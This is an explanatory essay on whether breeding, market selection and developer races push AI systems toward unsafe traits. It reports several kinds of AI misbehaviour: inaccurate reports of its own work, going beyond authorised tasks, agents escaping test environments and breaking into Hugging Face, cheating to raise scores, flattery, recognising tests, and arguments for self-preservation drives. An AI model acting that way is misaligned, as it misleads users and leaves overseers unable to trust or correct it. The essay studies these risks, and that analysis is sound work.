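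According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, the PNAS paper calls for AI reproduction to remain under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete". This would remove the problem of many breeders by stopping most of them from breeding AI systems, but it would require a drastic change, given how many models developers already share on Hugging Face.

### Several stages of selection

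Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also object that a company is only the first to select among AI systems. Even if the company selects for docility, platforms may later favour versions that hold users' attention or get past filters, and criminals may favour versions that are good at attacking computers. This later selection can bring back traits that the company removed.

An example shows how this could happen. Suppose a company's tests reduce rule-benders to 10 per cent of the agents it releases. If users then make five copies of each rule-bender and one copy of each other agent, rule-benders will make up 36 per cent of the copies. The company's tests worked, but users' choices about what to copy also affected how common rule-benders became.

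Boudry agrees that later selectors may want harmful things. He compares them to tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be as addictive as possible, and says the harm in such cases comes from human intentions, not blind evolution. He also objects to calling the resulting systems selfish. The PNAS paper raises the question of "who was controlling whom" when people bred cannabis for a stronger drug effect or sugar beet for more sugar. Boudry replies that, as with the cocker spaniels, people's preferences already explain the result.

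His explanation is better, but it is no reason to worry less. People cheated by AI agents are no better off if owners bred the agents to cheat than if the agents evolved to do so in the wild. The difference matters mainly for the remedy, because a government can tax or sue the owners, as it can a tobacco company, but in wild evolution no one is responsible.

Boudry later condensed his essay into a letter to PNAS, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded in July with *Reply to Boudry*. Their short reply doesn't return to the objections about the number of selectors and the stages of selection, so Boudry's answers to both remain unchallenged in this exchange. However, his answer on the stages grants most of what the objection claimed.

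### Breeding for intelligence

The third objection is that AI developers select for a different kind of trait than farmers did. According to the PNAS paper, farmers bred animals and plants for traits such as fur colour, the taste of milk and the size of corn stalks, which have little effect on whether people can control the animal or plant. AI developers select for cognitive capacity, which closes "the very gap that enables human control".

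Boudry answers that greater intelligence doesn't automatically bring a wish to dominate. Programmers have improved chess computers for decades, and they now far outplay the best grandmasters without becoming harder to control. He thinks a desire for self-preservation or dominance must come from either direct programming or thousands of generations of blind selection.

Both sides choose convenient examples. The list of superficial traits leaves out docility, which Boudry and Friederich emphasise and which does affect whether people can control a dog. But a chess computer, however well it plays, is easy to control partly because it can only play chess and cannot, for example, read its owner's email or spend its owner's money.

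An animal could also become harder to control without wanting to dominate anyone. A much cleverer cow might learn to open the gate to reach better grass. The farmer could breed calmer cows or buy a better gate, but would have to notice the problem first, and either solution would cost money. The objection is therefore partly about the cost of supervision, which Boudry's answer leaves out.

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues restate this concern as a trade-off between usefulness and controllability. An AI agent that asks permission before every purchase is easy to control, but many customers would prefer one that buys things without asking. They could select for less controllable agents even if all of them wanted obedient ones. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers several points from the reply but not this one. The omission is serious because the trade-off could arise among thoroughly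 domesticated systems.

### Judging a system by its behaviour

Müller and colleagues also argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems "phenotypically", meaning by what they do rather than how they work inside. Tests of this kind can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry says this is probably true and "not without risk", but that dog breeders worked the same way for thousands of years.

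The size of the risk depends on how rare the failure is and how widely people use the system. If a model fails on a fraction q of tasks, and developers test it on n independent tasks, the chance that they see no failures is

(1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose the model does something disastrous once in every 100,000 tasks. Developers who run 10,000 tests have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no disasters. They would need around 300,000 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, about ten a day will end in disaster.

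A dog breeder could also miss a rare fault, but the consequences would usually be smaller, because each puppy is different and a dangerous one can attack only the people near it. Exact copies of an AI model share the same fault and may work for thousands of companies at once. Boudry's comparison therefore shows that people can breed useful things without understanding them, but not that doing so is safe when the result can be copied on a large scale.

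The two sides also disagree about deceptive behaviour. Boudry argues that it lowers a model's fitness because AI companies respond by retraining the model. He cites a post by Will Rinehart, who found that models had come to score better on alignment tests, and calls this "domestication working as advertised". That may be right, but scores would also rise if companies removed only the deception their tests could detect, as in the earlier example in which inspections found no rule-benders while hidden ones multiplied. According to the July reply, deceptive behaviour gives AI systems leverage over people. Boudry answers that current models only appear to deceive, since they have no interests for deception to serve. His answer is relevant to whether models have motives, but a customer can lose money because of an agent's false statement even if the agent has no interests.

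A reader who commented on *What Does AI Want?* thought events had already blurred the line between domesticated and feral systems, citing an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI still decided which models to keep and train, so by the reproductive test these agents were more like a dog that slips its lead than a feral dog. The incident does show that people can lose control of what a system does while still controlling how it reproduces.

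### How much the two sides agree

Much of the July reply is about how urgently governments should act. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that governments should not wait for full scientific certainty before taking cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that governments should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible, since it may include the collapse of human society.

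Boudry objects that the principle often leads people to ignore the harm that refusing a technology can do. In his view, excessive caution about nuclear power caused tens of thousands of early deaths by prolonging the use of fossil fuels. He accepts that a special rule may be reasonable for catastrophic and irreversible risks. He also supports the other side's proposal to ban releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild, so the two disagree less about policy than their exchange suggests.

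They disagree more about how near the danger is. Müller and colleagues say that AI systems have already copied themselves without permission in tests, and regard this as a possible route out of the breeder scenario. Boudry says that AI has so far been under "total domestication". In another letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) suggest a way to make such disagreements easier to settle. They find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful, but say that regulators need measurable thresholds before they can act on it. They propose that regulators assess the whole system around a model, not just the model, for its capacity to evolve.

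### What foxes and hens suggest

The domestication argument assumes that breeders can get the temperament they want. The best-known evidence for this comes from Siberia, where the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding farmed silver foxes for tameness in the 1950s. He and his colleagues bred from the foxes that reacted most calmly to people. Over the generations, the foxes became friendly, and many sought out human company much as dogs do.

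This supports Boudry and Friederich, because the breeders obtained docile animals without knowing which genes were responsible. But the foxes also changed in ways nobody had selected for, and some had floppy ears, curly tails or white patches in their fur. Critics have pointed out that the foxes came from fur farms, where people had been breeding them for decades, so some of these features may have been present from the start. Even so, breeders have long known that selecting for one trait can change others, because the same genes often affect several traits.

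William Muir, an American geneticist, studied how breeding affects aggression in laying hens. Egg producers often kept several hens in one cage, where some pecked others to death. A farmer who bred only from the hens that laid the most eggs might favour aggressive birds by accident, since a hen can lay more by taking food and space from her neighbours. Muir instead selected whole cages, breeding from groups that did well together. Deaths fell sharply and egg production rose.

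Some invented numbers show why the unit of selection matters. Suppose four hens share a cage, and each lays 250 eggs a year if all are peaceful. A bully lays 20 more than she otherwise would, but makes each of her cage-mates lay 30 fewer.

| Bullies in the cage | Eggs from each bully | Eggs from each peaceful hen | Total eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 250 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 270 | 220 | 930 |
| 2 | 240 | 190 | 860 |
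| 4 | 180 | – | 720 |

Two farmers both want eggs and have complete control over which of their hens reproduce. In every mixed cage, the bullies lay more eggs than the peaceful hens. The farmer who picks the best layer from each of these cages will breed more bullies and collect fewer eggs as they spread, while the farmer who picks the best cages will breed peaceful hens.

A company that judges each of its AI sales agents by its own sales could make the same mistake if the most successful agents were taking customers from the others. It could correct this by judging the team as a whole. The harm is harder to correct when it falls on people outside the company. Muir's method works for a farmer, who owns every hen in the cage and loses money when one kills another. When an AI agent cheats a rival firm's customers, its owner may gain, and no single owner adds up the results for everybody.

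### Agents that became worse at arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether selection could also bring along an unwanted trait in AI agents. Each population had 20 agents, which earned money by doing sums with five-digit numbers. All the agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each question.

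Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, it also paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine, but the agent paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. Bankrupt agents left the market. To replace them, the researchers had the model rewrite the prompts of agents chosen at random from the five most profitable. The agents had no memory, got no feedback and had no information about the market's rules.

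After 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in the market that fined mistakes. In the market that charged for tokens, average use fell from 309 to 160 tokens, but accuracy also fell, from 37 to 10 per cent. Prompts in the fining market included instructions to work step by step and check calculations, whereas one in the token market began "You are a silent calculator". Models usually need to write out their working to get long sums right, so the prompts that saved tokens also led to wrong answers.

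The Price equation explains how selection can change a trait that nobody pays for. Let x be the number of tokens an agent uses and y its accuracy. Suppose, for simplicity, that an agent's fitness depends only on tokens, so that w = a − bx, where a and b are positive constants. The selection term for accuracy is then

Cov(w, y) = −b × Cov(x, y)

Selection for lower token use also lowers accuracy if agents that use more tokens tend to be more accurate, even though accuracy isn't in the fitness formula. Across the 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82.

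Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version without a market, removing two agents at random each round. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, although with only ten runs this could have been chance. If the rise was real, the model tended to improve the prompts when it rewrote them, an effect that belongs to the second term of the Price equation. The token market would then have lowered accuracy even though the rewriting tended to raise it.

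The experiment was deliberately simple. It used a single model, the agents never interacted, and the researchers already expected accuracy on the chosen task to depend on how much the model wrote. Few customers would keep paying for a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten, but people often buy advice, summaries or code that they cannot easily check. Buyers who choose these only by cost could drive down quality in the same way.

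Pilgrim and colleagues say the cheap, useless agents resemble Hendrycks's selfish ones, although none of them was pursuing its own interests. The results also support Boudry and Friederich, because the same procedure produced excellent agents when the market penalised mistakes. The outcome depended on whether the market's rules took account of the trait that people cared about.

### When a selector will remove a harmful trait

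The dispute about breeding is over whether selectors can see a harmful trait, want to remove it, and can do so without falling too far behind competitors. Boudry is fairly optimistic about all three as long as people control reproduction. Müller and colleagues worry most that tests will miss harmful traits, and Hendrycks worries most that competition will keep selectors from removing them.

Suppose that a company has noticed a harmful trait in its agent. Let H be the yearly cost of the harm, and b the share of it that the company has to bear through refunds, fines or lost customers. Let C be the yearly cost of removing the trait, and L the profit that the company would lose to rivals whose agents kept it. If the company cares only about money, it will remove the trait only if

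b × H > C + L

For example, an agent might mislead customers in a way that costs them $10 million a year, of which the company has to repay $1 million. Retraining the agent to be honest would cost the company $0.5 million, and it would then lose $2 million to less honest competitors. The company saves money by leaving the agent as it is, even though its managers know about the problem and would prefer an honest agent.

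A court could change that decision by making the company pay for half the harm, which would raise its share to $5 million. A regulator could change it by making every competitor remove the trait too. L would then fall to nearly zero, and the company would save $1 million by spending $0.5 million. If nobody could detect the trait, however, the court would have no case to hear and the regulator could not enforce its rule.

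## Does competition select against safe behaviour?

Both AI developers and their agents can behave safely. Developers do so by testing their models thoroughly and delaying a release when the results are bad, and agents by staying within their instructions and reporting honestly what they have done. Competition could discourage one kind of safe behaviour without discouraging the other, since a company that skips its tests may still happen to release an obedient agent.

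Hendrycks believes that competition has already eroded safety. He accepts that companies have some financial reasons to make their models safe, but says that the demand for performance outweighs them. Within days of ChatGPT's release in 2022, users got it to explain how to build a bomb and hotwire a car, although OpenAI had tried to make it refuse dangerous requests. ChatGPT still became very popular. The example shows that customers will tolerate some failures, but this one did most of them no harm.

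### What selectors pay for

Customers mostly want good work at a low price. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it advertised better slides and spreadsheets. It also said the model had beaten its rival Anthropic's strongest model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

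Customers want some kinds of safety too. An agent that deletes its owner's files or overspends on its owner's credit card is a bad product. OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier version, presents it as the smartest and most aligned model in the world. OpenAI presumably advertises alignment with people's intentions because it thinks some customers will pay for it. However, few customers can check such a claim, so they reward a reputation for alignment more than alignment itself. They also have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers.

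Investors want companies to grow and make profits, and they worry about scandals and lawsuits that could prevent this. But shareholders can lose only what they have invested. They lose no more from an accident that does ten times as much damage as the company is worth than from one that just bankrupts it, so they have too little reason to prevent the worst accidents.

Rival companies, like customers, affect which AI agents are selected. They copy whatever succeeds, and they put pressure on a careful company to release sooner, because its customers may leave while it is still testing.

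Armed forces need weapons that obey orders, don't attack their own side, and work when the enemy interferes. A drone that must wait for an operator's approval can do nothing if the enemy jams its radio link, so each side has a reason to let its drones choose their own targets. Armies would therefore select strongly for obedience to commanders, but much less for keeping a person involved in each decision.

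### Aviation and nuclear power

Boudry and Friederich cite aviation and nuclear power as competitive industries that became safer. Aviation is the better example. The British company de Havilland put the first jet airliner, the Comet, into service in 1952, well ahead of its American rivals. In 1954 two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean, and the authorities grounded the rest. Investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate flights, until the metal cracked. De Havilland lost its lead because of the unsafe design. Its redesigned Comet entered service in 1958, the same year as Boeing's 707, which outsold it many times over.

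The crashes had this effect because nobody could hide them and investigators could trace them to the design. The victims were the airlines' own passengers and crew, so airlines had a strong reason to choose another aircraft. De Havilland's competitors could also use the findings to avoid the same mistake without having a crash of their own.

Even in aviation, competition can work against safety. Boeing rushed to develop the 737 MAX because airlines were ordering a more efficient Airbus, and American regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. American regulators then grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, and Boeing lost about $20 billion. These penalties were severe selection against the faulty design, but they came only after the deaths.

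Nuclear power is a weaker example of competition, because many plants belonged to governments or to local monopolies that could pass the cost of safety on to their customers. But it shows how companies can acquire an interest in their rivals' safety, because a rival that saves money by being careless can also harm them. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, because they feared that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. Under American law, every reactor owner must also contribute to compensation if the damage from a serious accident at any reactor exceeds that reactor's insurance.

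AI companies have some of the same incentives, since one disaster could lead governments to restrict them all. But many harms from AI are harder to see than a plane crash. If an agent persuades a million customers to accept slightly less money than an insurer owes them, perhaps none will notice. Even when the harm is obvious, its source may not be, especially if someone has modified an open model. Aircraft also stay in service for decades, so what investigators learn from one crash protects passengers on many later flights. But AI companies replace their leading models within months, and some of what they learn about one model may not apply to the next.

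Hendrycks adds that a capable agent, unlike radiation from a damaged reactor, could plan around the measures people take to contain it. The agent might also hide the evidence that investigators need. Industries can learn from an accident only if it leaves someone able to do so.

With software, engineers can run the same model thousands of times without endangering any passengers, record everything it does, and correct every copy on their servers overnight. AI developers could therefore find many faults before an accident, but competition gives them a reason to stop looking early.

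### A race between safe and unsafe developers

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied this problem with evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when individuals copy those who do well. Here the individuals are companies, so selection acts on ways of developing AI, not on AI systems.

*Evolutionary game theory* (2023) describes a race between companies to be the first to build a very powerful AI. In each round, a company can play SAFE or UNSAFE. A SAFE company considers the dangers carefully, which costs it c and limits its speed to 1. An UNSAFE company skips some tests, pays nothing extra and moves at a higher speed, s. The first to finish wins a prize B, and two companies that finish together share it. If the winner has been unsafe, a disaster destroys everything it has gained with probability r.

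If the race is short and the prize is very large, the cost of safety and the income from ordinary products hardly matter. Each company's expected gain per round is then as follows, in units of the prize divided by the length of a safe race.

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe company | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe company | (1 − r)s | (1 − r)s/2 |

A safe company competing against an unsafe one finishes second and gets nothing. Two unsafe companies share the prize, as two safe ones do, but they reach it s times sooner if they avoid disaster.

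Companies earn more when all of them are safe than when all are unsafe if 1/2 is greater than (1 − r)s/2, which means that

r > 1 − 1/s

To find which strategy tends to spread, the model compares their average gains when a rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The safe company's average is 1/4 and the unsafe company's is 3(1 − r)s/4. Unsafe development therefore has the advantage if

r < 1 − 1/(3s)

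Between these two limits, competition selects a strategy that leaves the companies themselves worse off. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a follow-up study, uses the same range. If skipping tests makes a company 50 per cent faster, the range runs from a 33 to a 78 per cent risk of disaster.

At a risk of 60 per cent, for example, a company with a safe rival gains 0.6 if it is unsafe and 0.5 if it is safe. With an unsafe rival, it gains 0.3 if it is unsafe and nothing if it is safe. Each company therefore does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, but if both are unsafe they get 0.3 each, less than the 0.5 each would get if both were safe.

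Above this range of risk, companies have enough reason to be safe without a regulator. Below it, unsafe development spreads but also earns companies more on average, because the extra speed is worth the danger. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) concludes that only the middle range calls for regulation, and warns that punishing every company that takes risks can hold back useful innovation.

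That conclusion depends on whose losses count. In this simple version, a disaster costs the unsafe company its own gains and costs the public nothing. Han and colleagues also consider disasters that affect all the companies, but the people most at risk from advanced AI may not be in the race at all. If a disaster costs outsiders an amount D, universal safety becomes better for society when

r > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + D/B)

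Suppose outsiders lose nine times the value of the prize. With the same 50 per cent gain in speed, safety is then better for society at any risk above about 3 per cent. The companies' incentives haven't changed, so unsafe development still spreads at any risk below 78 per cent. Competition therefore gives the wrong result over a much wider range of risks than before.

The model also helps explain why inspections work better in some races than in others. A company caught skipping tests loses that round's income from its ordinary products. In the follow-up study, that income is 4 per round and the prize is worth 10,000. Spread over a race of 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, so losing 4 makes little difference. Over 10,000 rounds, the prize is worth only 1 per round, and the same loss can make unsafe development unprofitable. Ordinary penalties will therefore have little effect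 on companies that think they are close to a decisive breakthrough.

Nobody knows the real values of r or s, and some safety work makes products better rather than just delaying them. The model shows that a race can select against careful developers under reasonable assumptions, but not that the AI industry meets those assumptions. It also doesn't predict what the resulting AI systems will be like.

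### Training models to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how competition affects the systems themselves. The title comes from a popular essay that uses Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed children, as a symbol of competition in which everyone gives up something valuable to avoid losing. They trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories.

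A model wrote two versions of each message, and a simulated audience of 20 people commented on both and chose one. A different model, GPT-4o-mini, played every member of the audience, with a separate personality for each. El and Zou discarded the less popular message and trained the model to write more like the winner. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They then compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories, and had GPT-4o check the messages for harmful content. The instructions always told the models to be truthful.

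The results for text feedback include these:

| Task | Model | Contests won against the original | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misleading product claims | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misleading product claims | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
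| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. El and Zou also found that both models used more populist language in the campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more in the posts. Llama's social media posts were the only exception to the general rise in harm.

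El and Zou conclude that competitive success "consistently erodes alignment", but some of the increases are very small. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 in 1,024 to about 27, which could easily be chance. The rise in Qwen's false social media posts, from about 17 to 49, is much harder to dismiss. The paper's opening summary makes the sales result look worse than it was, because it pairs a 6.3-point gain from the simpler training method with a 14 per cent rise in deception from text feedback, rather than with the simpler method's own 5.7 per cent rise.

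It is also unclear how much the models gained by deceiving people. Llama's score rose by 5.9 percentage points after training, but its misleading pitches would have lifted it only 1.3 points above an even result even if they had won every contest. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as livelier writing or exaggerations that the checker missed. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won almost no extra customers. Some of the deception may therefore have been a side effect of training rather than a reason for success. Training a model on messages chosen at random would show how much deception the training produces when the audience has no influence.

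The simulated audience is the greatest limitation. It was realistic in one respect, because when people compared Llama's pitches with the originals, they preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases. But simulated customers never receive the product, so they can't discover that it isn't silicone, ask for a refund or write a bad review, and no court fines the seller. The experiment therefore sets the loss from distrust to zero in the earlier inequality, in which an unscrupulous agent spreads if it gains more from cheating than it loses through distrust. The results are most relevant to markets where people choose quickly and rarely discover the truth, as with many social media posts.

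### How users kept GPT-4o alive

Real users have selected for flattery too. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the usual model in ChatGPT, and people soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote, including absurd business plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers as a reward in training, and that this had weakened the influence of the reward that kept flattery in check. Users who tried the update before its full release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released it.

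People apparently liked individual flattering answers but disliked a model that flattered everyone. Praise can seem deserved in a single conversation, but comparing screenshots made the pattern obvious and embarrassing. OpenAI could fix it by restoring the previous version. The same users thus selected for flattery when they saw only their own conversations and against it when they also saw other people's.

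When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users campaigned to bring the old model back. Some missed its usefulness for particular tasks, while others described losing a friend. OpenAI restored it only for paying subscribers, but soon made GPT-5 warmer as well. Users' attachment to GPT-4o helped it survive, and the model didn't need to want to survive for this to happen. Their attachment also helped pass one of its traits to its successor, which may have mattered more than the old model's survival.

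The reprieve ended in February 2026, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. Its remaining admirers protested again, without success. By then, several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with the model had contributed to relatives' suicides. Users can strongly influence which systems last, but OpenAI chose the default model, and most people used it.

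### Two developers' decisions in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more dangerous. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier promise in the policy to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

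This is the logic of the race model, in which a safe company gets nothing when it competes with an unsafe rival. Later versions of the model include companies that play safe only under certain conditions, and Anthropic's new policy resembles their strategy. The policy is good evidence that competition can change what a developer is willing to promise, but a company can drop a promise to pause and still reject models that deceive people.

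In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after its tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and went beyond the tasks that people had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. An agent that gives up less easily is more useful, but it may also be more likely to continue when it should stop and ask.

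Anthropic released a competing model on the same day, so OpenAI accepted a delay that put it at a commercial disadvantage. This counts against the view that competition always forces developers to release whatever performs best. But OpenAI was also under unusual pressure to be careful. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, that a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was days away, and that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks. The same conditions had made safety profitable in aviation, where accidents were visible and careless companies faced legal consequences.

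OpenAI had also stopped training its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its own research systems, and they found previously unknown ways to escape. OpenAI fixed the faults and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

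The rejected model's lineage probably didn't end, because OpenAI planned to train it further. Seven weeks after the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its work, and the model it released was still worse than GPT-6 Astra on a closely related trait. Retraining may have improved considerably on GPT-6.1, but OpenAI's comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show by how much.

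Other evidence about GPT-6.2 is more favourable. The security company Gray Swan tests how often models cheat to get a high score instead of doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest in the comparison, and 4.1 per cent for two of Anthropic's models. The rate was 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Competition does not seem to strongly favour or punish this kind of cheating, at least for now, since some leading companies still have reason to reduce it and others can still sell models that cheat often.

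OpenAI also reports that GPT-6.2 showed more signs than GPT-6 of recognising when it was being tested, so it may behave worse in real use than these scores suggest.

Leaders of both companies called in September for slower AI development. OpenAI said that the industry hadn't solved its safety problems well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). Companies in the middle range of the race model would make the same request, since each would gain if everyone slowed down but lose by slowing down alone. Market leaders might also want a slowdown to protect their lead, so such statements don't prove that the model is right.

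### Losing influence to obedient AI

Competition might harm people even if it never selected for disobedient or dishonest agents. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over society through the ordinary incentives of companies and governments. This could happen without any AI system being hostile or any one breakthrough causing it.

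Companies treat people well partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems can do the work more cheaply, companies that refuse to use them may go out of business. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated industries can care less about its citizens' goodwill, as some governments that rely on oil revenue already do. People would then have less power to demand that companies and governments look after them, even if every AI agent involved did exactly what its owner asked.

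In this argument, selection acts mainly on companies and states, and favours those that depend least on people. Breeding docile AI systems wouldn't prevent this selection and might speed it up, because institutions would hand over more work to systems they trusted.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. This is a serious difficulty because advanced AI depends on chip factories, power stations and heavy investment. If millions of people lost their incomes, companies would lose customers, and governments would probably face unrest long before they could do without public support. Either could slow AI development or lead voters to restrict it. Kulveit and colleagues don't think the outcome is inevitable, and recommend regulation and international coordination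 to prevent it. Their scenario is most plausible if people lose influence so slowly that they don't resist until they have little left to bargain with.

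## Would selection favour self-interest and ambition?

People could lose influence to AI systems that want nothing for themselves, so whether competition would also produce self-interested or ambitious systems is a separate question. Hendrycks concedes in his appendix that selfish behaviour need not involve self-preservation or power-seeking. If an agent spreads better by sharing power with its offspring, it also has reason to make them slightly different from itself, because a rival that found a weakness in one of several identical copies could defeat them all. Selection can also favour less power, and Hendrycks gives the example of elephants, which evolve to become smaller and weaker where they have no predators.

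Self-preservation, power-seeking and similar traits increase an AI agent's fitness in some environments and reduce it in others. Even where such a trait helps, the agent may benefit from the behaviour without having the motive.

### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate because the two went together in our ancestors. Among often violent primates, intelligence was the key to social dominance, which brought more offspring. But Zador and LeCun see intelligence as only a means of reaching goals, and compare it to horns, which help an animal fight without making it want to. They add that AI systems did not go through the natural selection that gave animals a survival instinct, so people can give these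 systems whatever goals they like.

Evidence from other intelligent animals supports this view. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight because only the strongest can mate with receptive females. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. The sexes presumably don't differ enough in intelligence to explain this difference in behaviour.

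The psychologist Steven Pinker argued similarly in *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018). He writes that reasoning in human brains "comes bundled" with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection is inherently competitive. He argues that a machine designed by people could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

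All three are right that a system can be very intelligent without wanting power. However, the elephant example also shows that a drive to dominate evolves when the winners of contests leave many more offspring. Hendrycks predicts that AI agents will face contests of this kind. His argument is about what competition will do to AI systems in future, so the fact that they have not evolved so far does not answer it.

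AI systems may also have acquired some evolved motives already, because language models learn from human writing, and people cling to life, compete and seek power. A model could pick up these habits even if selection among AI systems had never favoured them. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* treats this early exposure to human writing as an important difference between AI training and natural selection. It emphasises that a model that understands honesty and helpfulness from the start is more likely to have motives built on those concepts. But the same writing also teaches the model about jealousy and revenge.

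### Survival as a means to an end

Another reply to the sceptics doesn't depend on evolution. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, avoid harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Suppose an agent has to keep a factory supplied for a year. It can't do so if someone switches it off before the year ends, so it has a reason to prevent this even if it doesn't value its own existence.

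This is the idea behind instrumental convergence. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded from it that "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe" (quoted by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow).

Pinker thinks scenarios such as an AI turning the planet into paperclips refute themselves, because an AI clever enough to do that would be clever enough to understand that nobody wanted it. But he also insists that thinking is different from wanting. If so, an AI could understand what people meant without having the goal of doing it.

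Instrumental convergence concerns a single agent's reasoning, so it doesn't require a population, inheritance or rivals. The agent must be able to plan, and it will seek survival only as far as survival serves its goal. Selection can produce survival behaviour even in a bacterium, which doesn't plan, but it takes many generations.

The two arguments can also lead to opposite predictions. If an agent's only goal were to shut itself down at five o'clock, reasoning about that goal would lead it to stay on until five and then shut down. But if agents that ignored the deadline left more copies, selection would gradually replace it with agents that stayed on past five.

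The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists some exceptions to the drives. If two AIs have the same goals, the less capable one may destroy itself so that the other can take control. An AI might also aim to use as few resources as possible. The wiki treats such cases as rare, and they may be rare among all possible goals, but developers don't choose goals at random. Many customers would pay for an agent that does its job with as little computing power as possible and then stops.

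### Self-preservation

Self-preservation raises an agent's fitness if the agent can affect how long it lasts and leaves more successors by lasting longer. A program that spreads without permission is the clearest case, because administrators will delete it if they can. The trait can also help an agent doing a legitimate job that takes months, since its owner wants it to recover from crashes and power cuts.

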